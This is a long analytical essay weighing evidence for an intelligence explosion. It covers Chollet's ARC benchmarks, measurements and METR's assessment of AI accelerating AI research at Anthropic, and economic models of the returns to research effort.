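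### Chollet's own tests

Chollet has done more than most critics to make his view testable. In 2019 he published a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), with a paper that defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. Memorised knowledge helps little because every puzzle uses a different rule.

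He later co-founded ARC Prize, a foundation that runs the tests and a yearly competition. It has released two harder versions of the tests. The technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) notes that each task in ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least two untrained members of the public. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal.

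In a post that Simon Willison quoted, Chollet wrote that failing even the first version signified "a near-total inability to adapt or problem-solve in unfamiliar situations".

At the end of 2025 the results were still ambiguous. ARC Prize (2025) announced that the best entry in its competition had solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and nobody had won the grand prize, which requires 85%. Commercial models did better. By late December the startup Poetiq had reached 75% on the public tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, well above the average person's score, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

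The games in ARC-AGI-3 held out for only a few months. In the spring of 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two of the best models then available. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* found it scandalous that models which could refute an Erdős conjecture still scored 7.8% on games that ordinary people can play. ARC Prize's *Results* shows what happened next:

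| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Progress in the competition, whose winning programs can run offline, was almost as fast. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%.

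GPT-6's score in the table depends on the harness, the software ARC Prize uses to connect a model to the game. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, where a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. It scored 99.9% in a second harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories. Faisal notes that GPT-6.2 also needed the second harness for its 100%.

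The higher figure is at least as fair a comparison with people, because human players also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treated the lower figure as the one the benchmark supports, and ARC Prize does think a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness.

The two harnesses also allow a direct test of Chollet's claim about brains and situations. Replacing GPT-5.6 with a better "brain", GPT-6 Astra, raised the score in the standard harness from 7.8% to 62.7%. Moving Astra from the standard harness to the other one, at its low reasoning setting, raised its score from 17.5% to 98.0%. Chollet was right that performance depends on a system's situation, but wrong to conclude that improving the system alone achieves little.

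Astra also did well by his definition of intelligence. On 96% of the levels it needed fewer actions than the median person who completed them, and on average it used about half as many. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency. But the run that scored 99.9% cost almost $19,000, while human testers received about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

Chollet's claim that there is no general intelligence to improve was *mixed* at the end of 2025. Language models covered far more subjects than the "hyper specialized" systems he had described in 2017, but they still handled unfamiliar situations poorly. As of December 2026 the claim is *contradicted*, in the practical sense that matters for self-improvement, because a single model can now do research mathematics, write software and learn new games from fewer actions than most people need. However,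 ARC Prize does not consider Astra an AGI, and ARC Prize's games are much simpler and more predictable than the real world.

### How Chollet's view has changed

Chollet was slow to accept that language models could get this far. In an August 2024 keynote, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, he argued that much of their apparent progress came from superficial, brittle fixes. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, from late 2025, he still held that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". That is compatible with the later progress, since developers had by then added a great deal of reinforcement learning. But after Astra's results in September 2026, he said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and moved his expected date for AGI closer, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas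 acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

Chollet's case against an explosion now relies less on the absence of general intelligence and more on the claim that intelligence has a ceiling. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes a post in which Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", meaning the rate at which a system turns experience into skill. Chollet compares raising that rate to making a ball rounder, where further work eventually makes almost no difference. Towell agrees that intelligence is not a single number like height, but thinks the rest of the post is mostly wrong.

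The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* also rejects a single scale of intelligence. It warns against drawing broad conclusions from an AI's silly mistakes or from its high score on one kind of test.

A ceiling of this kind is plausible, because no learner can extract more from an observation than the observation contains. But Chollet has not shown that people or current machines are close to it, and Astra's games suggest that the typical person is not. The ceiling also applies only to how much a system learns from each piece of experience. It does not limit how fast the system runs or how many copies of it work at once, which were the advantages Barak had in mind in 2017.

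Chollet is now working on a self-improving system at his company, Ndea. The system is designed to write a small program for each new problem from a library of reusable parts. According to The Decoder, the plan is for it to add new parts to the library as it solves problems, so that it gets better at later ones. In an interview summarised by Summify, Chollet said that AGI could arrive as early as 2030 and might need fewer than 10,000 lines of code, working on a large base of knowledge. According to the same summary, Ndea prioritises recursive self-improvement and efficiency over scale. In 2017 Chollet had already accepted that self-improving systems exist, and denied only that they explode. ARC Prize is considering how its next tests could measure recursive self-improvement.

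## AI that speeds up AI research

Chollet's project at Ndea is one way to connect AI to its own improvement. Since 2017 most of the evidence has come from a more ordinary arrangement, in which a company's researchers use its current model to help build the next one. The same feedback argument applies to both:

1. AI research consists of tasks, such as writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try next.
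2. AI systems can take over some of these tasks and do them faster or more cheaply than people.
3. Faster research produces better AI systems sooner.
4. Better systems can take over more of the tasks, which speeds up research again.

As with Good's successive redesigns, step 4 leads to an explosion only if AI's growing contribution outweighs the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

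### A program that rewrites itself, or an industry that automates its work

In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky placed the feedback loop inside a single program that could inspect and rewrite its own code, including the parts that do the rewriting. He knew of an earlier attempt, EURISKO, which Lenat wrote before he started Cyc. It could change its own rules of thumb and even its rules for finding new rules, but the improvements stopped after some early successes. Yudkowsky compared this with a pile of uranium just short of a chain reaction. If each improvement leads to 0.9994 further improvements on average, the process dies out, and at 1.0006 it runs away. Self-improvement should therefore contribute very little until one system passes that threshold, and everyone else's research continues at human speed.

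Drexler's 2019 report started from how companies produce AI systems. People propose designs, write code, collect data, train models, test them and keep the ones that work. Software can take over these steps one at a time, and each automated step helps produce better software for the rest. As the automated share approaches 100%, development approaches full recursive self-improvement, even though no system modifies itself. Drexler considered this the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. He also thought that people could oversee it without slowing it down much, by setting goals and inspecting results while machines handled the details. If he was right, AI's share of research should grow gradually, and any acceleration should begin well before research is fully automated.

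Events at Anthropic look a lot like what Drexler described. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the company's history into stages. Until 2023 people wrote the code themselves. They then copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 they had agents edit whole files. Now agents run code on their own and delegate hours of work to other agents. Claude, the company's model, writes code that people use to train a different model, so none of this requires Claude to alter itself.

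Drexler's main claim, that automation would proceed task by task and would not need a self-modifying agent, is *borne out* at the end of 2025 and in December 2026. The claim that the loop would begin with a program rewriting itself is *contradicted* at both dates, but the claim that much more capable systems might do this later is *not yet tested*. Yudkowsky had already given self-rewriting a smaller role by 2017.

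Drexler's expectation of many specialised services has a *mixed* record. One general model now writes Anthropic's code, reviews it, runs experiments and proposes new ones, which is much less specialised than he had in mind. But Anthropic's staff give each running copy a bounded job, which is close to what he meant by a service. If agents ever build and train new models without people, disagreement about his expectation may depend on whether a company's whole fleet of models counts as one system.

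### METR's trials with programmers

AI could write most of a company's code and still barely speed up its research. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested whether AI speeds up experienced developers. Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and ran it with Anthropic's models of the time. The developers took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI.

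The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. This mistake may matter more than the slowdown, because much of the later evidence about AI companies consists of employees' estimates of their own speed.

The trial is weak evidence about AI research in general. It covered a small group of developers who knew their projects so well that an AI assistant could add little to their knowledge. Many were new to Cursor, and the projects had strict standards that AI-written code often failed to meet. The developers were also maintaining existing software, whereas AI researchers write a lot of throwaway code for experiments.

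METR started a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. By the following February its researchers no longer trusted the data, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the trial was losing the people who probably gained most from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who signed up. Some participants now ran several agents at once, which made the time they spent on any one task much less informative. METR nevertheless concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the newer models sped developers up materially, and probably by more than the raw data suggested.

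Other evidence from late 2025 was no easier to interpret. Anthropic reported that its heaviest internal users estimated their own speedup at a median of 2x and a mean of more than 3x. In a LessWrong discussion that wunan started, a sceptic dismissed these numbers, citing METR's trial. In October, a writer at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because people use AI to write a lot of very low-value code.

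The evidence that AI was noticeably speeding up AI progress was therefore *mixed* at the end of 2025. AI had clearly taken over some research tasks, and AlphaEvolve had slightly shortened Gemini's training, but nobody had shown that research as a whole was faster. Progress on public measures of capability had sped up, but Epoch AI attributed this mainly to the arrival of reasoning models, which did not require automated researchers.

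### Anthropic's account of its own work

Anthropic has since published several measures of how much Claude contributes. The bottom row comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), and the other rows come from *When AI builds itself*.

| Measure at Anthropic | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | low single digits (before February 2025) | over 80% (May 2026) |
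| Code merged per engineer per day | 1x (2024) | 8x (spring 2026) |
| Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks | about 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
| Speedup Claude achieves on a small training program | about 3x (May 2025) | about 52x (April 2026) |
| How often Claude's suggested next step beats the researcher's | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |
| Research and development that Claude leads, with only high-level human supervision | 1% (March 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |

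Anthropic itself calls the eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. The figure counts lines, and an AI may use more lines than a person would for the same job. AI also writes code for tasks that would not have justified an engineer's time before. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would hardly have had an engineer spend four years on it, so the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of other work.

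Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, still thought the number was informative. Kwa (2026) assumed that each line of code was as good and as concise as before and ran the figure through several standard economic models. All of them implied that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagreed, and a simplified version of the reasoning shows where they might. If code accounts for a third of the value of research and other work for the rest, then under a common formula, eight times the code with the same amount of everything else doubles output (8<sup>1/3</sup> = 2). If researchers are instead waiting for experiments to finish, more code may add almost nothing.

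Employees gave higher estimates. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that a literal fourfold gain would mean the company would be just as happy to give up AI if its technical staff could instead do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. It considered this very unlikely. METR (2026) had similar doubts about an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, and criticised its small sample, framing and coarse questions.

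The tests of research skill are more convincing, though each has a limitation. In the training-program test, Anthropic gives Claude the code for training a small model and asks it to make the code run faster without failing any correctness checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4x speedup, so 52x is far beyond human performance, but the task has a fixed goal and an automatic score. The comparison of next steps used 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, so Claude's suggestions were compared with worse decisions than researchers typically make, and another copy of Claude judged them. The rise from 51% to 64% is still good evidence that newer models make better suggestions than older ones.

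Claude has also run a whole project. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

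The remaining measure is the share of research that Claude leads, which Campbell (2026) put in the headline of *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. It comes closest to measuring what Drexler predicted, and its rise from 1% to 26% in five months is remarkably fast, but it doesn't measure how much faster research gets done. If the work that Claude leads would have taken 26% of the staff's time and now takes none, the same people can do 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times, as much. The real gain is larger if Claude also helps with the other 74%, and smaller if it mostly leads work that people would have skipped.

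None of these figures measure whether the models improve faster. In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled the speed. According to Benzinga (2026), the company was less confident of this than before, because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further progress.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

As an outside check, Anthropic then let METR examine its internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interview about fifteen employees. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on this from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

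The main evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, so models the company never released also count. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

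In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the unreleased internal models ruled out a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change of pace, though he acknowledged that one could argue for this from the public models alone. Adding the latest of the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Other choices in the analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists METR's two possible explanations for why this is lower than the figure for Anthropic alone. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR settled on "around twice" the old rate, and would not have been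 surprised by 1.3 or 3.

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration but stressed that this was very uncertain. If 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 is due to AI, then AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Applying the same share to the 1.4 figure gives about 1.3. METR was confident that the most obvious alternative, faster growth in training compute, was not the cause. But it thought causes other than AI probably contributed to the initial pickup in late 2025. The old rate may also have been unusually slow.

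Readers cannot check the reasoning behind the 80%, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could only list the kinds of evidence it had seen, including intermediate measures of training, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work.

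There is some reason to think that Anthropic's public statements understated the speedup. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared the public August report with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic put the speedup just below 2 and said it was plausibly higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

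The estimate covers well-specified tasks, meaning a program or another model can grade them. Anthropic might have improved its models much less on messier work. The Associated Press story by Chan and Huamani (2026), *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, also mentions disagreement within METR's team.

Even so, the claim that AI noticeably speeds up AI progress is *borne out* as of December 2026, at least at Anthropic. Most of the plausible range for the speedup is well above 1. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who follows this question closely, had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz. The evidence is weaker for the rest of the industry, and a reader who distrusts redacted evidence could reasonably keep the verdict at mixed.

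Researchers can also look for an effect outside the companies. In an August 2026 study listed among METR's *Notes*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had increased the rate of discovery. Anyone can repeat this kind of analysis without a company's permission. But a wave of new theorems would mostly be evidence that the models are good at mathematics, whereas step 3 of the feedback argument requires faster progress in AI itself.

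### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra (2026) did the calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the day after METR's assessment came out. She works at METR but had no part in the project and did not see the redacted evidence.

Cotra's calculation treats a model's capability as the product of the compute used to train it and the efficiency of the methods. Suppose each used to contribute half of the growth. If total growth doubles while training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to contribute three times as much as before, since 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. She allowed for a range of two to three times.

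Better methods require both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, the pace of progress in methods grows with the square root of the researchers' speed, so making progress two to three times as fast takes researchers who are four to nine times as fast. A company that moves faster also uses up the easy ideas faster. AI's help therefore has to keep growing to maintain the new pace, and Cotra guessed that the speedup needed by now was about tenfold. Anthropic's staff have informally put it at about twelvefold.

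This agreement is less reassuring than it looks. A tenfold speedup here means that researchers do everything ten times as fast, including thinking and talking to each other. In the spring, Redwood's author considered even a fourfold speedup very unlikely, and Kwa's argument from code showed only that the gain was above twofold. If the required speedup seems too high, that is also a reason to suspect that AI has raised the overall pace by less than METR estimated.

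Part of the answer may be that AI saves compute as well as labour. An agent that makes training code run faster lets a company run more experiments on the same chips, and the square-root rule then overstates how much research labour is needed. A 52-fold improvement on a small test program certainly won't carry over to code that experts have spent years optimising, but a much smaller improvement would still matter.

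Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company crosses it when progress is twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible reason for the speedup. In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it might cross this threshold imminently, though Cotra thought it already had.

### Acceleration that sustains itself

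A company can double its pace with AI's help and still be a long way from an intelligence explosion. Suppose AI research tools doubled everyone's speed tomorrow and then never improved again. Progress would be faster for a while, but it would slow down as ideas became harder to find, and only more people and more chips could prevent that. In a self-sustaining acceleration, improvements in AI are enough to make the next improvements come sooner, even without more people or chips. Yudkowsky compared reaching this point to a uranium pile going critical. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 commentary by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham in METR's *Notes*, discusses both possibilities. It comments on a new economic model of AI that accelerates AI research, which Cunningham and his coauthors used to study whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself.

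A rough calculation shows how fast AI's contribution would have to grow to sustain twice the earlier pace of research. Suppose that, before AI helped much, a company had to double its research input (people and experimental compute together) every year to keep the same pace. At twice that pace, it gets through two years' worth of ideas annually, so its input has to quadruple each year. Hiring and new chips still supply a doubling, and AI has to supply the other. Under Cotra's square-root rule, AI's speedup of the researchers must then grow fourfold a year. If the company stopped hiring and buying chips, AI would have to supply the entire quadrupling, and the speedup would have to grow sixteenfold a year.

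Anthropic's staff reported a speedup of about 4x in March 2026 and about 12x by early November, a growth rate of roughly fivefold a year. If these reports are accurate, that growth is enough to sustain the doubled pace while the company keeps expanding, but far too little if it stops expanding.

The result depends heavily on the assumption about ideas. If research input had to grow by only 50% a year, the requirement without new staff and chips would drop from sixteenfold to about fivefold, and Anthropic would be at the threshold. The returns to research effort, r, which compare growth in effective research labour with the rising difficulty of new ideas, therefore matter more than the exact size of today's speedup. The two staff estimates are also a weak basis for a growth rate, because one came from a poll and the other from informal reports, and the developers in METR's trial could not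 tell whether AI had made them faster or slower.

METR's more direct evidence suggests that the loop still relies on people. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life". But Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR had found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis too.

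Cotra extended the recent trend and found that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, though she called the extrapolation naive. It assumes that AI's help will keep growing faster than the problems get harder, which one year of data can't establish. METR's 1.9 is an average over the year, so it is equally consistent with a steady pace at twice the old rate and with a pace that was still rising in October.

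Self-sustaining acceleration is *not yet tested* at either date. A clean test would need a company whose models improved faster and faster while its workforce and stock of chips stayed the same, and the leading developers are still expanding both.

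## Diminishing returns to research

Chollet thought the history of science showed how a self-improving system behaves, since scientists use old discoveries to make new ones. In the passages that MIRI quoted, he called modern scientific progress "measurably linear". He judged that physicists achieved about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous half-century, that mathematics was moving not much faster than in 1920, and that medicine had improved at a constant rate for decades.

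His argument has four steps:

1. Science improves itself, because each generation works with the knowledge and instruments of the one before.
2. The people, money and equipment devoted to science have grown exponentially.
3. Progress has still been only linear. The founders of a field take the easy discoveries, newcomers need longer training, and specialists find it harder to follow each other's work.
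4. AI that improves AI is a system of the same kind, so it should also advance at a roughly steady pace.

Chollet's example for step 3 was Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in a single paper in 1948. Chollet thought no later researcher would advance that field as far. This argument is better than the one from the no-free-lunch theorem, partly because economists had begun to measure diminishing returns to research.

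### Eighteen times the effort for the same progress

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which the *American Economic Review* published in 2020, Bloom and his coauthors chose technologies with a steady measure of improvement and calculated

research productivity = growth rate ÷ number of effective researchers.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" counts effective researchers by dividing spending on research by the wage of a skilled worker. In the simpler growth models of the time, a fixed number of researchers produces a fixed rate of growth, so research productivity should stay constant.

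"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that research productivity had fallen in computer chips, farming and medicine. The number of transistors that fit on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s to 2014, or about 35% growth a year, while the research effort behind this grew 18-fold. Each effective researcher's contribution to the growth rate therefore fell by about 7% a year, to an eighteenth of its starting level. For the United States as a whole, by the paper's calculations, research effort must double every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

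This supports Chollet's claim that research takes growing effort, but not his claim that progress is linear. A quantity that doubles every two years grows exponentially and looks linear only on a logarithmic scale. Chollet never said which scale he meant. He also claimed that no complex system in the real world grows by a constant multiple each period. Yudkowsky replied that world GDP is an obvious counterexample.

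AI software is another counterexample. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months). The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two other estimates, 6 months and 7.5 months.

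By the end of that period, it took many more people working on AI to keep the rate of improvement roughly constant. The claim that ideas get harder to find was therefore *borne out* in AI at the end of 2025. It is still *borne out* in December 2026, because although progress has sped up, AI has also added a great deal of research labour. Cotra's guess that researchers had to work about ten times as fast to double the pace of progress fits diminishing returns.

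### Constant brains and improving ones

Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent scientific progress had been linear, though he blamed bureaucracy for much of it. He did not accept that this tells us much about AI. "Our brains don't scale to hold it all," he wrote, and every new human has to start learning from scratch because nobody can copy knowledge from one brain to another. He argued that the history of science shows what happens when the problems get harder and the brains stay the same, whereas an AI research effort could also improve the brains doing the research.

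He also looked at a period when brains did change. Human ancestors' brains grew steadily over the last few million years, and he inferred from this that extra brain tissue was bringing increasing returns. This is weaker evidence, since evolution selects for survival and reproduction, and a larger brain can help with both without being any better at research.

Chollet could reply that science did gain capacity, through more scientists and better computers. But the gain came mostly from population growth and larger budgets. A better chip helps engineers design the next one, but it doesn't produce more engineers. Once AI can do all the work of a researcher, better software produces more researchers, because the same chips can run more copies of the AI. Yudkowsky is right that the two cases differ, but this doesn't show that the extra researchers would be enough to keep up with the harder problems.

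### When growth speeds up

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a standard equation from the economics of innovation to work out when they would be. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are among the authors, as are Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The equation is

dA/dt = A<sup>1−β</sup> · E<sup>λ</sup>.

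Here A is the quality of AI software, for example how much it can do with a given amount of compute, and E is effective research labour. The exponent λ describes how much progress extra researchers add. If λ is 1, doubling the labour doubles the progress. λ is lower if researchers often duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements become harder to find.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

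(1/A) · dA/dt = A<sup>−β</sup> · E<sup>λ</sup>.

If research labour stays constant, as in Yudkowsky's case of constant brains, the growth rate falls as the software improves. With β = 1, dA/dt in the original equation is constant, so progress is linear.

After full automation, labour depends on the software. If new software needs half the compute to run each AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many. Labour is then proportional to quality, or E = kA, and substituting this into the growth rate gives

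(1/A) · dA/dt = c · A<sup>λ−β</sup>, where c = k<sup>λ</sup>.

The returns to research effort are r = λ/β. As A rises, its growth rate increases if r is above 1, stays constant if r is exactly 1, and falls if r is below 1.

Chan and colleagues start their worked example from a recent estimate that software quality, measured by training efficiency, doubles every 4.5 months. They take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>0.39</sup>, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If λ were 0.7 and β were 1.0, r would be 0.7 and each doubling would take 23% longer than the last (a factor of 2<sup>0.3</sup>).

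| Doubling of software quality | Months needed if r = 1.39 | Months needed if r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 10.3 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 15.7 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 23.8 |
| All nine together | 17 | 107 |

Nine doublings make the software 512 times better in both cases. In the first case they take 17 months, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. In the second they take almost nine years, and progress is still slowing down. AI still improves when r is below 1, and a 512-fold improvement in nine years would be remarkable in most industries.

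The 17-month figure depends on some generous inputs. If the first doubling takes eight months, as in the older data, the tenfold speedup takes about 31 months. A λ of 1.40 is also odd, because doubling the number of researchers would then make progress 2.6 times as fast. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) takes λ to be at most 1. With λ at 1 and r still at 1.39, the speedup takes about 23 months. These changes delay the acceleration but don't prevent it, so most of the disagreement is about r.

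### What history implies about r

If quality and research effort have both grown at steady rates, the two exponents must have balanced each other, and r is the time effort took to double divided by the time quality took to double.

In Bloom's data, the effort behind computer chips rose 18-fold over about four decades, doubling roughly every ten years. Ch
density doubled every two years, so r was about 5. For the whole economy, effort has to double every 13 years and income per person doubles about every 35, so r is about 0.4. Surprisingly, then, the paper's most famous example of diminishing returns comes from a field whose r was far above 1. Chip density did not grow explosively because a denser chip did not automatically enlarge the workforce that designed the next one. The figure of 5 is also too high for comparisons with AI software, since Bloom's measure of effort includes equipment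 as well as people, and Chan and colleagues are asking what happens when labour grows but the supply of chips doesn't.

So falling research productivity does not settle whether AI progress would accelerate. That question requires estimates specific to AI. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compared the rate of software improvement in several areas of machine learning and computer science with the growth in the number of researchers. Software had probably improved faster, which puts r above 1, but the value of r is sensitive to the data. If research effort doubled every year, the eight-month estimate from Ho and colleagues would give an r of 1.5, while the ends of their interval would give 2.4 and 0.86.

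The worked example in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) uses estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates for three subfields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, with 90% credible intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the third interval excludes values of r below 1.

Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published in each subfield. This misses contributions from neighbouring fields, but a broader count would include people who contributed nothing. The estimates also use training efficiency, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to run each one. Nobody knows whether r is similar for training efficiency and for the efficiency of running models.

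The growth of compute is a more worrying problem because it probably biases r upward. Some algorithms, including the transformer design behind today's language models, help a lot in large training runs but very little in small ones. Researchers who compare old and new methods at today's scale credit the whole gain to better software, although part of it would not have appeared without the extra chips. That part would be missing in a software-driven intelligence explosion, because the stock of chips stays roughly fixed.

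Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this weakens the case but expects the effect to be small. He argues that AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and compute does not grow much in that time. Comparing this quarter's method with last quarter's would attribute little of the gain from extra chips to software, while a comparison across ten years could attribute a lot of it. This argument is reasonable for what companies may know privately, but less reassuring about the published estimates, because they cover long periods.

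An experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) suggests that the bias could matter. Patel and Han took a public model design and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations of the two. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, doubling every 13 months. This is much slower than the progress measured at larger scales, and if research effort doubled every year, r would be about 0.9. But the experiment leaves out any advances the leading companies kept secret, and it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

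There are also reasons to think r is higher than estimated. Most estimates ignore progress made after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning behind much of the progress since 2024. They also treat a better researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, but an excellent researcher may do work that no number of mediocre ones could. I have little confidence in my own reading without new data, and I can't determine from any published correction which of these errors is largest. An r somewhat above 1 seems only slightly more likely than not.

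### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Ramez Naam, a technology forecaster and novelist known for predicting the fall in solar prices, was much more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimated in September that the self-improvement loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, and he expects very rapid progress compared with almost any other technology. But he argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that large gains in coding produce only small gains in research, and that companies need exponentially more resources to maintain their pace. If so, better AI may be necessary just to prevent a slowdown.

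The feedback loop can be weak today even if r is above 1. The formula for r assumes that doubling software quality doubles research labour, which is true only after full automation. While people still do much of the work, the same doubling might add only 15% to effective labour, and the loop would be far too weak to cause an intelligence explosion even with an r of 1.5. Naam is also asking about fully autonomous research, but his figure relies on data from companies that have not achieved it.

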